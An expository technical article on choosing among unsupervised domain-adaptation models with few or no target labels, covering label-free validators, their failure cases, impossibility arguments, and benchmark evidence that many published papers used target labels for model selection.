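# Choosing among models from unsupervised and domain-adaptation methods with small labeled validation sets

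## What a method trained without target labels leaves to be chosen

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning methods for adapting a model to unlabeled data. The model learns from labeled data of a related kind, the source domain, and from unlabeled examples of the data it will be used on, the target domain. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a classifier that recognizes animals in photographs and now has to recognize them in drawings. The team has plenty of drawings, but none is labeled with the animal it shows.

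The team first takes a network already trained on a large general collection of images and trains it further on the labeled photographs. This source-only model does well on photographs and worse on drawings. Office-Home, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, includes a similar case, with photographs as the source domain and clip art as the target domain. Musgrave and colleagues measured 45.0 percent accuracy for the source-only model in that case.

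The team then adapts the network by training it on batches of labeled photographs and unlabeled drawings together. Each training step adjusts the network to classify the photographs correctly and to represent photographs and drawings in similar ways. On the clip-art task, the best algorithm reached 57.2 percent, and two algorithms did worse than the source-only model. Even these figures are higher than a team with only unlabeled drawings should expect, because the researchers used the true clip-art labels to choose each algorithm's settings.

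The procedure doesn't determine which algorithm to use, how strongly to align the two kinds of picture, or when to stop training. So the team tries several options, saves copies of the network during training, and ends up with many trained models, of which it can ship one. In ordinary supervised learning, it would test them all on labeled examples it had set aside and choose the best, but here the only labeled examples are photographs.

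### Which labels each setting has

The word "unsupervised" in UDA refers only to the target domain; the source domain may have millions of labels. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, call adaptation unsupervised when the target data have no labels, semi-supervised when some of them do, and supervised when both domains have labels. They add that authors use these terms in different ways, so it is worth checking what a given paper means. Methods go without target labels because labeling takes a lot of work. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which annotators mark what every region of the image shows, each image took about an hour and a half to label.

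Semi-supervised learning (SSL) trains on a few labeled and many unlabeled examples of the same task, with no second domain. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers usually build such a problem. They take a fully labeled dataset, keep the labels of a small part and treat the rest as unlabeled. For CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small photographs, researchers usually keep 4,000 labels.

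In weak supervision, every training example has a label that is easy to produce but unreliable. Someone writes rules, such as "a comment that asks readers to visit a channel is spam", and each rule labels the examples it applies to. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) gives a formal version in which a label model combines each example's labels into one weak label, and an ordinary classifier trains on the weak labels as if they were true.

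### From a training run to one model

A network's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Its hyperparameters are settings that a person or a search program has to choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) point out in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* that every UDA algorithm has several hyperparameters, including the stopping time. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, so choosing a checkpoint amounts to choosing a stopping time after the fact.

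Supervised learning fits parameters on a training set, compares hyperparameter settings on a validation set, and measures the final model once on a test set. Domain adaptation has two domains, a source and a target. Musgrave and colleagues split most of their domains 80/20 into training and validation sets, which gives four sets for each source-target pair. Both source sets are labeled. The selection step may use them and the unlabeled images in the target training set. The target validation set is used only for the final test, where it stands in for the data the model will receive once deployed.

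All the trained models that compete for the job form the candidate pool: every algorithm, hyperparameter setting, random seed and checkpoint. A validator is a rule that gives each candidate a score, and the team ships the candidate with the best one. As a formula, for a pool $\Theta$ and a validator $V$, the choice is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} V(\theta).$$

Several validators work without target labels. Most of them use the source labels or measure how confident and well spread the model's predictions on the target images are. Oracle selection replaces the validator's score with accuracy on the full set of true target labels. Researchers can do this on a labeled benchmark but not in deployment, and it shows the highest accuracy of any model in the pool.

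The selection gap is the difference in target accuracy between the oracle's choice and the model selected. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and has to move from one collection of scans to another. The oracle's choice had 93.2 percent target accuracy. The best of 13 label-free validators selected a model with 85.7 percent, a gap of 7.5 points, and identifying that validator as the best required target labels.

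### Why the value of the objective does not settle the choice

Most of these algorithms minimize a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adapt}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, is the classification loss on the source domain, which measures how far the predictions for the photographs are from their labels. The second, $L_{\text{adapt}}$, typically measures how much photographs and drawings differ in the network's internal representation, and computing it requires no labels for the drawings. The weight $\lambda$, a hyperparameter, sets the strength of the adaptation.

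Although training lowers $L$, choosing $\lambda$ by picking the model with the lowest $L$ fails because changing $\lambda$ changes $L$ even when the network stays the same. A network with $L_{\text{cls}} = 0.20$ and $L_{\text{adapt}} = 0.50$ has an $L$ of 0.25 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 0.70 if $\lambda$ is 1. Whenever $L_{\text{adapt}}$ cannot be negative, as with losses that measure a distance, raising $\lambda$ never lowers $L$ for any network, so the lowest attainable $L$ never falls as $\lambda$ grows. Picking the smallest $L$ therefore tends to select the smallest $\lambda$ on the list, which means no adaptation if the list includes zero.

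Choosing the stopping time raises a different problem. Within one run $\lambda$ is fixed, so the values of $L$ are comparable, but $L$ tends to fall throughout training, and the rule therefore favors late checkpoints even if accuracy on the drawings peaked much earlier. Neither term of $L$ measures errors on the drawings, so $L$ can be close to its minimum while every drawn cat and dog is misclassified. This happens if the network classifies every photograph correctly but places the drawn cats where it places the photographed dogs, and the drawn dogs where it places the photographed cats, because the photographs and drawings still look alike as whole collections.

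*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a precise one-dimensional example of this. A single function classifies two domains without error. A transformation then maps both domains onto the same interval so that their distributions coincide, but the correct labels at each point are opposite in the two domains. Any classifier is then wrong at each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a source error of 2 percent means a target error of 98 percent. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a similar case, in which the usual method of matching the feature distributions while classifying the source domain well does worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source domain would have carried over to the target.

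These constructed examples show that a model with a low $L$ can be terrible, but they don't show how often this happens. Alignment clearly helped most algorithms on the clip art, but the team can't tell from $L$ whether its own run is one of the good ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies the underlying problem, which is that success in adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities that nobody can observe.

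### How many candidates there are

The pool is larger than the word "choice" might suggest. Xiong and colleagues worked with ten UDA algorithms. They ran each with three values of $\lambda$ (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) and saved 50 checkpoints per run:

$$10 \times 3 \times 50 = 1{,}500 \text{ candidates}$$

The figure slightly overstates the number of candidates for any one task, since one of the ten algorithms is specific to brain scans and another to chest X-rays. But a finer search would produce more candidates, because the researchers tried only three values of one hyperparameter and did not vary the learning rate. They also repeated their runs over several random seeds or splits of the data and averaged the results. A hospital that kept the repetitions as separate candidates would have several times as many. Ericsson and colleagues had a similar number, 1,200 for each pair of domains, from six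 algorithms with ten hyperparameter settings each and 20 checkpoints per run.

Xiong and colleagues note that earlier work mostly selected checkpoints within one algorithm, which would leave 150 candidates at a time in their setup. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines the task more broadly, as finding a single checkpoint to deploy among all algorithms, settings and training iterations. The team with the drawings faces this broader task. They don't know which algorithm suits drawings, and the algorithm that did best on another group's benchmark may have relied on that group's labels.

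### Validating with the labels or training on them

To compare the candidates directly, the team could pay an annotator to name the animal in 200 drawings and then test all 1,500 candidates on them. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls the use of labeled target data controversial and objects that anyone who has such labels could train on them instead, which often gives better results. Musgrave and colleagues also argue that labeled target data should go into training, because a few labels are better than none, and that the problem is then no longer unsupervised. It is therefore hard to justify using the labels only to choose a model, even though without any labels the team has to choose without knowing how accurate the candidates are on the drawings.

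The same difficulty arises in semi-supervised learning and weak supervision. Oliver and colleagues found that many semi-supervised learning papers using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, kept only 1,000 training labels to simulate scarcity but tuned hyperparameters on the standard validation set of roughly 7,000 labeled images. In a real application, they note, those 7,000 images would be the training set. In weak supervision, *Losses over Labels* (2022) observes that WRENCH, a widely used benchmark, reserves 10 percent of its data for validation, which is often enough to train a supervised model. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports that the best recent weak supervision methods rely on a validation set with clean labels to select their models.

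VisDA is a large competition in adapting models from synthetic to real images. Its organizers could not publish the test labels, and the source labels were of limited use across such a wide gap, so they released a separate, fully labeled domain for model selection only. Ericsson and colleagues consider this fair, but note that a practitioner may not have another labeled domain, and that the best settings for that domain may not be the best for the target.

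Training on the 200 labeled drawings still leaves choices to make, because the new model has its own learning rate and stopping time, and no labels remain to set them. Cross-validation eases the problem. The team could, for example, split the drawings into five parts, then train five times on four parts and test each time on the fifth. Every label is then used for both training and testing, but this takes five times the computation. Oliver and colleagues warn that even this may often be insufficient when labels are few. Labels too few to teach a network anything may still be enough to rule out the worst models. Some of the models that Musgrave and colleagues trained for the clip-art task had an accuracy of 1.5 percent, about what random guessing among the benchmark's 65 kinds of object would give, and very few labels are needed to identify those.

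The common-sense argument is inconclusive, so one has to test whether a procedure that uses labels only to select a model produces a better one than a procedure that trains on the same labels. The answer also affects how to interpret published scores. The algorithm that scored 57.2 percent on clip art never trained on clip-art labels, but its hyperparameters were chosen through 100 steps of random search, using the true labels to evaluate the results. It is unclear how much of the score is due to this use of the labels.

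The same question matters to people who want truthful answers from language models. One proposal is to find a handful of truth-like features inside a model without labels (properties of its internal activity that behave as consistently as truth would), then pick the right one using a few questions whose answers people trust. If the method's success depends mostly on those trusted answers, it will be weakest on the questions people wanted it for, which are the ones whose answers nobody can check.

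## Scoring candidate models without labels

The team with the drawings still has 1,500 candidate models and no labeled drawings. It can score the models using only the labeled photographs, the unlabeled drawings and each model's outputs on both. Researchers have developed more than a dozen scoring methods, called validators, that use these inputs. Each validator relies on an assumption about how the two domains are related, and it can score a bad model highly when that assumption is false.

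### Scores that reuse the source labels

Source accuracy is the share of held-out photographs that a candidate classifies correctly:

$$V_{\text{src}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_c p_c(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Here $p_c(x_i)$ is the candidate's predicted probability of class $c$ for photograph $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the true label. The rule assumes that a model that is better on photographs is also better on drawings. It fails when adaptation slightly lowers accuracy on photographs but greatly raises it on drawings, because the source-only model then scores higher.

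Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found this problem on DomainNet126, a collection of clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. When they chose checkpoints by source accuracy, six algorithms matched the source-only model to within 0.1 points on all 12 tasks, because the unadapted model had the highest source accuracy. One of the six, DANN, trains a network until a second network can't identify an image's domain. With oracle selection, DANN would have gained 9.7 points over the source-only model when adapting from clip art to photographs.

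Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV), which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, gives more weight to the photographs that resemble drawings. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the photographs, $q(x)$ the density of the drawings and $\ell$ the candidate's loss on an example. The target risk is the average loss on the drawings, and You and colleagues restate the identity that turns it into an average over photographs:

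$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ell] = \int \ell\, q(x)\,dx = \int \ell\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose 80 percent of the photographs have busy backgrounds and 20 percent have plain ones, while 20 percent of the drawings have busy backgrounds and 80 percent have plain ones. The density ratio $w$ is then 0.25 for busy photographs and 4 for plain ones. A model that errs on 5 percent of the busy pictures and 30 percent of the plain ones has a source error of 10 percent. Weighting the errors by $w$ gives $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.30 = 0.25$, which is the correct error on the drawings.

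The identity holds only if the same picture would have the same label in both domains, a condition known as covariate shift. It also requires every kind of drawing to have some counterpart among the photographs. If stick figures appear only among the drawings, $p$ is zero there, and no weighting of the photographs can account for them. If the domains overlap only a little, a few photographs may have enormous weights, and the estimate then depends on which photographs happen to be in the sample. On VisDA, the synthetic-to-real competition data, You and colleagues found that IWCV selected a model with 54.7 percent accuracy, while unweighted source error selected one with 66.4 percent.

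They designed deep embedded validation (DEV) in 2019 to control these weights. DEV computes the weights from the candidate's own features, the internal representation in which adaptation has already brought the two domains closer together. A small classifier $M$ learns to tell the features of $n_s$ training photographs from those of $n_t$ drawings, and $M(f)$ is its probability that features $f$ come from a photograph. Bayes' rule turns that probability into a density ratio for each held-out photograph:

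$$w_i = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{1-M(f_i)}{M(f_i)}$$

The average of $w_i\ell_i$ over these photographs is the weighted estimate of the target risk. DEV then adds a correction known as a control variate. True density ratios average exactly 1 over the source domain, because $\int (q/p)\,p\,dx = 1$. If the weights in the sample happen to average 1.1, and large weights go with large weighted losses, the estimate is probably too high, so DEV lowers it in proportion. With $L_i = w_i\ell_i$, $W_i = w_i$ and bars for averages, the score is

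$$\hat R_{\text{DEV}} = \bar L + \eta\,(\bar W - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}$$

and the candidate with the lowest $\hat R_{\text{DEV}}$ wins. With the best coefficient $\eta$, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between weights and weighted losses.

Dividing by $\operatorname{Var}(W)$ makes the estimate unstable when the weights are almost constant, as they tend to be after successful alignment. Suppose $M$ is slightly miscalibrated and all the weights are close to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The losses average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by chance their correlation with the weights is 0.1. Then $\eta$ is about $-45$, the correction adds 4.5, and the estimated risk is 4.7. If the chance correlation is $-0.1$ instead, the estimate is about $-4.3$. The usual classification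 loss can't be negative, but choosing the model with the lowest estimated risk would favor this candidate over any whose risk was estimated accurately.

Musgrave and colleagues saw DEV scores approach infinity on a real task. They proposed a variant, DEVN, that divides the weights by their maximum and then shifts them to average 1. This makes $\bar W - 1$ always zero, so the correction disappears. When the weights are nearly constant, the score is close to the ordinary source loss and has the same weaknesses.

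Moving from pictures to features also makes the covariate-shift condition harder to meet. You et al. describe DEV as an unbiased estimate of the target risk, but this holds only if the same *features* have the same label in both domains. The network described earlier, which swaps drawn cats and dogs, violates this condition even if every picture has a clear label. Its importance weights are all near 1 and its source losses are near 0, so DEV estimates almost no error on the drawings, although the network misclassifies all of them.

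Reverse validation scores a training run by adapting a second model in the opposite direction. The team first adapts a model from labeled photographs to unlabeled drawings and uses it to label the drawings. It then trains a second model, treating those predicted labels as true and the photographs as unlabeled, and measures that model's accuracy on the photographs. The method assumes that the first model's errors will lower the second model's accuracy. But if the first model swaps cats and dogs and the second repeats the swap, the two errors cancel and the run gets a perfect score. The method also doubles the training time, and because it compares whole runs, choosing a checkpoint within a run requires another validator.

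### Scores that look at the predictions on the target

Other validators measure how the candidate behaves on the drawings. Target entropy is a measure of its confidence:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

Entropy is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. Picking the candidate with the lowest average entropy therefore favors confident models, on the assumption that their confidence comes from being right.

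Suppose the team has 100 drawings, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs, and three candidate models. A is the source-only model, B is well adapted, and C has been aligned so strongly that it calls every drawing a dog. The table also includes two scores, which the following paragraphs define. Higher is better for both.

| Candidate | Probability for its chosen class | Classes it predicts | True accuracy | Mean entropy | Information maximization | Soft neighborhood density |
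|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 50 cats, 50 dogs | 70% | 0.611 | 0.082 | 3.92 |
| B | 0.90 | 50 cats, 50 dogs | 88% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 3.89 |
| C | 0.99 | 100 dogs | 50% | 0.056 | 0.000 | 4.60 |

Selecting by entropy gives C, which is no better than a coin toss. Ericsson and colleagues observed an extreme case in test-time adaptation, where a model adapts separately to each small batch of unlabeled images. The algorithms they tested included TENT, an existing method that trains by minimizing entropy. When they also used entropy to choose among TENT's candidate models on Office-Home, the selected models averaged 2.4 percent accuracy, even though the candidates included a source-only model with 57 percent.

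Information maximization adds a check for the collapse in candidate C. It requires individual predictions to be confident and the predictions as a whole to be varied:

$$V_{\text{IM}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

C's average prediction is as lopsided as each single one, so the two terms cancel and its score is zero. B's average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, so its score is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$, which ranks B first. But a candidate D that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with probability 0.99, would score even higher, at 0.637, with an accuracy of zero.

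The formula also favors balanced classes, which many real datasets don't have. AIBL, one of the brain-scan collections that Xiong and colleagues used, has 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 477 without. A classifier that labeled all of them correctly with full confidence would score only 0.41. One that split them evenly between the two diagnoses could score 0.69, even though it would misclassify at least 36 percent of the scans.

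Scores are also less reliable when the training objective resembles them. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models on the information-maximization score and raised its weight $\lambda$. The score kept improving as $\lambda$ rose, while target accuracy fell sharply. They also used each validator to choose among nine values of $\lambda$ on the 12 Office-Home tasks. For the alignment algorithm CDAN, a relative of DANN, choosing by entropy was 3.9 points worse than the best choice. It was 26.2 points worse for MCC, which trains the model to make less ambiguous predictions, so low entropy is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

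Adding source accuracy to the information-maximization score cut the losses to 0.3 and 0.5 points. This combination still failed when the researchers trained on the information-maximization objective, so they replaced the candidate's classifier with a new one not used in adaptation. Their final version also checks whether predictions stay the same when the image is slightly altered, because they found that predictions for wrongly aligned images were less stable.

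Soft neighborhood density (SND) ignores confidence and looks at how the target examples cluster. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, motivated it with a toy problem in which alignment moves target points into the wrong source class. The aligned model is confident and wrong, so entropy favors it over an unadapted model that does better. To compute SND, take the candidate's output probabilities for each drawing, scale them to unit length, and let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of drawings $i$ and $j$. Then

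$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad V_{\text{SND}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.05, which makes $P_{ij}$ tiny for all but close neighbors. The score is high when each drawing has many neighbors about equally close to it. The score relies on the assumption that nearby drawings belong to the same class, so a good model gathers them into dense groups and a bad one splits them up.

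If a model gives the same output for every drawing, all the neighbors are equally close and the score reaches its maximum, $\log(N-1)$. Candidate C does this and scores $\ln 99 = 4.60$. B forms two groups of 50 and scores about $\ln 49 = 3.89$, so SND here ranks the three candidates in the reverse of their true order. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that identical outputs produce a very large score and advise checking that the model still does well on the source training data. This check might not catch C, which may classify photographs well. SND also gives B and the label-swapping D the same score to two decimals, because exchanging the names of two clusters doesn't change their density.

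Instead of scoring each candidate alone, one can compare it with the others. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (July 2026) uses existing validators to nominate models and then measures agreement with the nominees. For each algorithm $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$, every validator $v$ in a set $\mathcal{V}$ nominates its favorite checkpoint $\theta_{a,v}$. The nominees' averaged probabilities give a reference label for each unlabeled target example $x_j$:

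$$\tilde y_j = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{a,v} p_c(x_j;\theta_{a,v})$$

A candidate's score is the share of each reference class's examples that it assigns to that class, averaged over the classes. The candidate with the highest score is deployed, and the nominees are used only to select it.

Using the nominees' average prediction as the reference works if the nominees make different mistakes, which then cancel out, but fails if they share a mistake. For example, if most of them classify drawings of wolves as dogs, perhaps because they all started from the same pretrained network, the reference will also label those drawings as dogs, and the only candidate that classifies them correctly will lose points.

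### Two worlds that look the same without labels

The label-swapping model defeated one score after another, and there is a general reason for this. Take a target domain with two classes and imagine two worlds. They contain the same photographs with the same labels, and the same drawings, but the true label of every drawing in world 2 is the opposite of its label in world 1. Training sees identical data in both worlds, so it produces the same candidates. A label-free validator also sees identical data, so each candidate $\theta$ has the same score in both. Its accuracies, however, satisfy

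$$\text{acc}_2(\theta) = 1 - \text{acc}_1(\theta)$$

A validator that selects a 90 percent accurate model in world 1 selects the same model in world 2, where that model is 10 percent accurate. A ranking that is perfect in one world is the reverse of the correct ranking in the other. Randomizing the choice doesn't help, because the expected accuracies in the two worlds still add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or less.

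For cats, there is a good reason to reject world 2: a drawn cat has the ears and whiskers of a photographed one. But that reason depends on knowledge about drawings that is not in the unlabeled data. Partial reversals are easier to imagine. For example, a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves mostly on images of sick patients could appear mostly on images of healthy patients at another hospital.

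Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions about the source and target distributions domain adaptation needs to succeed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their results concern learning, but selecting a model is no easier in general. If the pool contained every possible labeling, a validator that always found the best one would be a learning method that needs no target labels.

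Two of the assumptions in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* are that the unlabeled distributions are close and that some classifier in the class under study has low error on both domains. The two-worlds argument shows why neither is enough alone. If the drawings are distributed exactly like the photographs, the first assumption holds, but the labels may still be reversed. If the drawings and photographs don't overlap, a sufficiently rich class contains one classifier that is right about both domains in world 1 and another that is right about both in world 2, so each world satisfies the second assumption. Covariate shift holds too, because no picture has two labels in either world, but the data still don't show which classifier is right.

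A well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues combines the two assumptions. As *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) explains, it limits the target error by a sum of three terms:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{distance between the domains} + \beta$$

The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest error any single classifier could achieve on the two domains combined. A team can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but not $\beta$. In a deep network, all three depend on the learned features, so $\beta$ can grow during training while the other two shrink. This happens when alignment matches cats in one domain with dogs in the other, and a validator that tracks only source error and the distance between domains will rate the result highly.

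*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes much stronger assumptions in the learner's favor. As listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), they are that some classifier from a known, small class makes no errors on the target, and that every point is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. Even then, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. The 2012 paper also shows that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabeled target data, and the learner needs only the ordinary amount of labeled source data. Unlabeled target data can therefore be provably useful, provided the assumptions hold.

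### How well the scores choose in practice

No theorem can establish how often real domains resemble world 2, so researchers have tested validators on labeled benchmarks, hiding the target labels during selection and then using them to check the choice. Validators usually did well when their inventors ran the test. On VisDA, DEV selected a model with 72.4 percent accuracy, against 72.6 for selection by true target error, but You and colleagues were choosing among at most 25 settings of a single algorithm. Saito and colleagues reported that SND came close to the best choice in 80 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues then ran both validators on all 12 Office-Home tasks with CDAN, where SND lost 11.4 points on average and DEV lost 4.1. They note that the SND paper reported results for only two of those tasks, and on these two the loss was 2.6 and 0.7 points.

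In 2022, Musgrave and colleagues ran the first large-scale benchmark of validators. They trained ten algorithms with 100 hyperparameter settings each on 31 tasks and saved 20 checkpoints per run, for a total of 1,000,000 checkpoints. They compared validators by the rank correlation between score and true accuracy, with extra weight on the top-ranked checkpoints. An unweighted rank correlation can be misleading because a validator that ranks a checkpoint with zero accuracy first, and all the others correctly, gets a nearly perfect correlation but selects a useless model. On the Office-Home task from photographs to art, entropy had an unweighted correlation of 0.85 and a weighted one of 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40 to 70 percent all had about the same entropy.

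SND did worse than all the other validators. Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, even though it failed on DomainNet126. The best combination overall was MCC with ClassAMI. ClassAMI, which the same paper introduced, measures how well the predicted classes match the clusters in the model's features. The combination came within 2.3 points of oracle selection on average, while the best validators for the other algorithms fell 1.7 to 6.3 points short. The researchers used the true labels to match validators to algorithms, so a team without labels shouldn't expect to do as well.

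In 2023, Ericsson and colleagues compared 15 validators on 21 pairs of domains. The correlations between validator score and accuracy ranged from $-0.60$ to 0.65. The best validator, another measure of agreement between predictions and clusters, selected MCC models with an average accuracy of 69.7 percent. The source-only model reached 63.5 percent and the oracle's choice reached 72.4 percent, so the best validator achieved about 70 percent of the possible gain on these everyday images. Models selected by SND averaged 34.5 percent accuracy across six algorithms, far below the source-only model.

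Xiong and colleagues repeated the test on medical images in August 2026 and made it harder by selecting from the checkpoints of all algorithms together. Their eleven scenarios cover Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and glaucoma in two kinds of eye image. With ten algorithms, 13 validators and repeated runs, they evaluated more than 80,000 checkpoints. The pools contained good models. The oracle's choice averaged 84.5 percent, close to the 87.5 percent of a model trained on labeled target data, and it beat the source-only model in every scenario.

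Finding those models was much harder. The best validator's selection gap averaged 6.4 points and reached 10.6 on a move from general chest X-rays to those of children. The best pairing of an algorithm with a validator did better, with a gap of 3.7 points on the brain-scan task compared with 7.5 for the best validator alone, but it still fell short of the oracle in every scenario. Both sets of results overstate how well the validators would work in practice, because the researchers used target labels to identify the best validator and the best pairing separately for each scenario, whereas a hospital would have to choose one beforehand. With three other network architectures, the gap on the children's X-rays was still between 6.1 and 8.3 points.

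Part of the gap may come from how the study measures it. The oracle picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the same examples used to report that accuracy, so luck inflates its result. The target validation set for the brain scans has only about 100 examples, so a 90 percent accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best of many checkpoints can score higher than it would on new patients. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, however, because the X-ray datasets are much larger and the gap still averages 5.8 points across their four scenarios, compared with 7.3 across the five brain-scan scenarios. The largest single gap is also on X-rays.

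The study also showed that a validator can choose badly because its correlation with true accuracy varies with the algorithm and the task. On one eye-image task, a validator that favors confident and varied predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy for one algorithm's checkpoints and $-0.42$ for another's. For a single algorithm, ClassAMI's correlation was 0.53 on a brain-scan task and $-0.51$ on an eye-image task. A validator with a negative correlation tends to rank worse models above better ones, and a team without labels can't detect this.

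The scores ranked checkpoints less well when different algorithms were pooled. On one brain-scan task, source error ranked the checkpoints of a single algorithm reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.57. When the researchers ranked the ten best-scoring checkpoints from each algorithm together, the correlation was $-0.04$. A plausible explanation is that each algorithm shifts the score by its own amount, regardless of accuracy, so scores that are comparable within one algorithm are much less comparable between algorithms.

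The agreement method from July 2026 was designed for this kind of mixed pool. The same research group tested it on seven brain-scan and X-ray scenarios, where it selected models with an average accuracy of 84.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for DEVN, the best single validator. Agreement ranked first in five of the seven scenarios. Its gap to the oracle was 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for DEVN. Any match between these gaps and the August average is a coincidence, because this test used DEVN for all seven scenarios, while the August study chose the best validator separately for each scenario.

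When validators could nominate from the whole pool instead of within each algorithm, accuracy dropped to 81.7 percent, lower than the 83.0 percent from averaging every checkpoint without validators. The researchers suspect that a validator choosing from the whole pool picks mostly from algorithms whose training objective resembles its own criterion, a weakness that Chen and colleagues had deliberately exploited.

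The August study suggests that this method can fail. It built an ensemble from nominees in the same way, with one checkpoint per algorithm from every validator. Averaged over the eleven scenarios, the ensemble reached 78.0 percent accuracy, about level with the 78.2 percent of the best validator chosen in hindsight. Using a small budget of target labels did slightly better than both. But on one two-class X-ray transfer that the July paper had not included, the ensemble was only 55.1 percent accurate, while the best validator selected a model with 74.9 percent accuracy. If the hospital in that scenario had used such an ensemble as its reference, it would have ranked its candidates by how well they matched predictions little better than chance.

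## Target labels hidden in published adaptation results

A hospital that picks among its adapted models without labels gets one that scores several points below the oracle. Most published results don't include that loss, because the researchers used the target labels to choose their models. Musgrave and colleagues established this in 2021 by reading other researchers' code. They collected 49 adaptation papers that seven leading conferences accepted between 2015 and 2021. For each paper, they noted how far the best algorithm beat the usual baselines and how the researchers chose the model they reported.

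### What the code did

Of the 49 papers, 35 came with an official code repository. Thirty of those repositories used full oracle selection, two used a labeled subset of the target, and one used target labels for the hyperparameters but not for the stopping time. So 33 of the 35 repositories needed target labels to choose a model, even though the problem assumes that none are available. The other two used source accuracy and target entropy.

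None of the 35 papers mentioned full oracle selection, and 24 named no validator. Of the 11 that named one, only two had code that matched, and both said they used a labeled subset. Another six claimed to use reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV (two papers each), but the code for five of them used the oracle and the code for the sixth used target entropy.

A few of these mismatches may be innocent, because released code isn't always the code that produced the published numbers. But that can hardly explain finding them in 30 of 35 repositories.

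### Where a 20-point lead went

New algorithms' reported leads over DANN, a standard baseline from 2016, had been growing for years. On the Office-Home task where the newest algorithms beat DANN by the most, their average lead was 4.0 points in papers from 2017, 11.5 in 2018 and 20.3 in 2021. On Office31, an older and smaller benchmark of office objects, the average lead rose from 1.2 points in 2017 to 15.7 in 2021.

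Musgrave and colleagues then reimplemented the algorithms of 20 papers, along with a few simple baselines, and ran them on 19 transfer tasks. Twelve tasks came from Office-Home, six came from Office31, and one involved transferring from plain handwritten digits to a modified version of them. They ran 100 random hyperparameter trials for every algorithm, including DANN, on every task. For each algorithm and task, they used the oracle to select the best trial, trained four more models with that trial's settings, and averaged the five runs.

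| Widest lead of the best algorithm, in points | Office31, papers of 2021 | Office31, rerun | Office-Home, papers of 2021 | Office-Home, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the source-only model | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Over DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Each figure in the table comes from the task with the widest lead, so the figures can come from different tasks. The 20.3-point lead was for adapting from product pictures to art. On that task, the best algorithm in the rerun beat DANN by only 3.5 points. The 7.9-point lead was for adapting from clip art to product pictures. Averaged over all twelve Office-Home tasks, the best algorithm, MCC, beat DANN by 4.1 points. Simply minimizing entropy, an idea from 2005, beat DANN by one point. Seven of the published algorithms did worse on average than the source-only model, even with oracle-selected settings.

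The rerun also used the oracle, so something other than taking the labels away made the lead shrink from 20.3 to 7.9.

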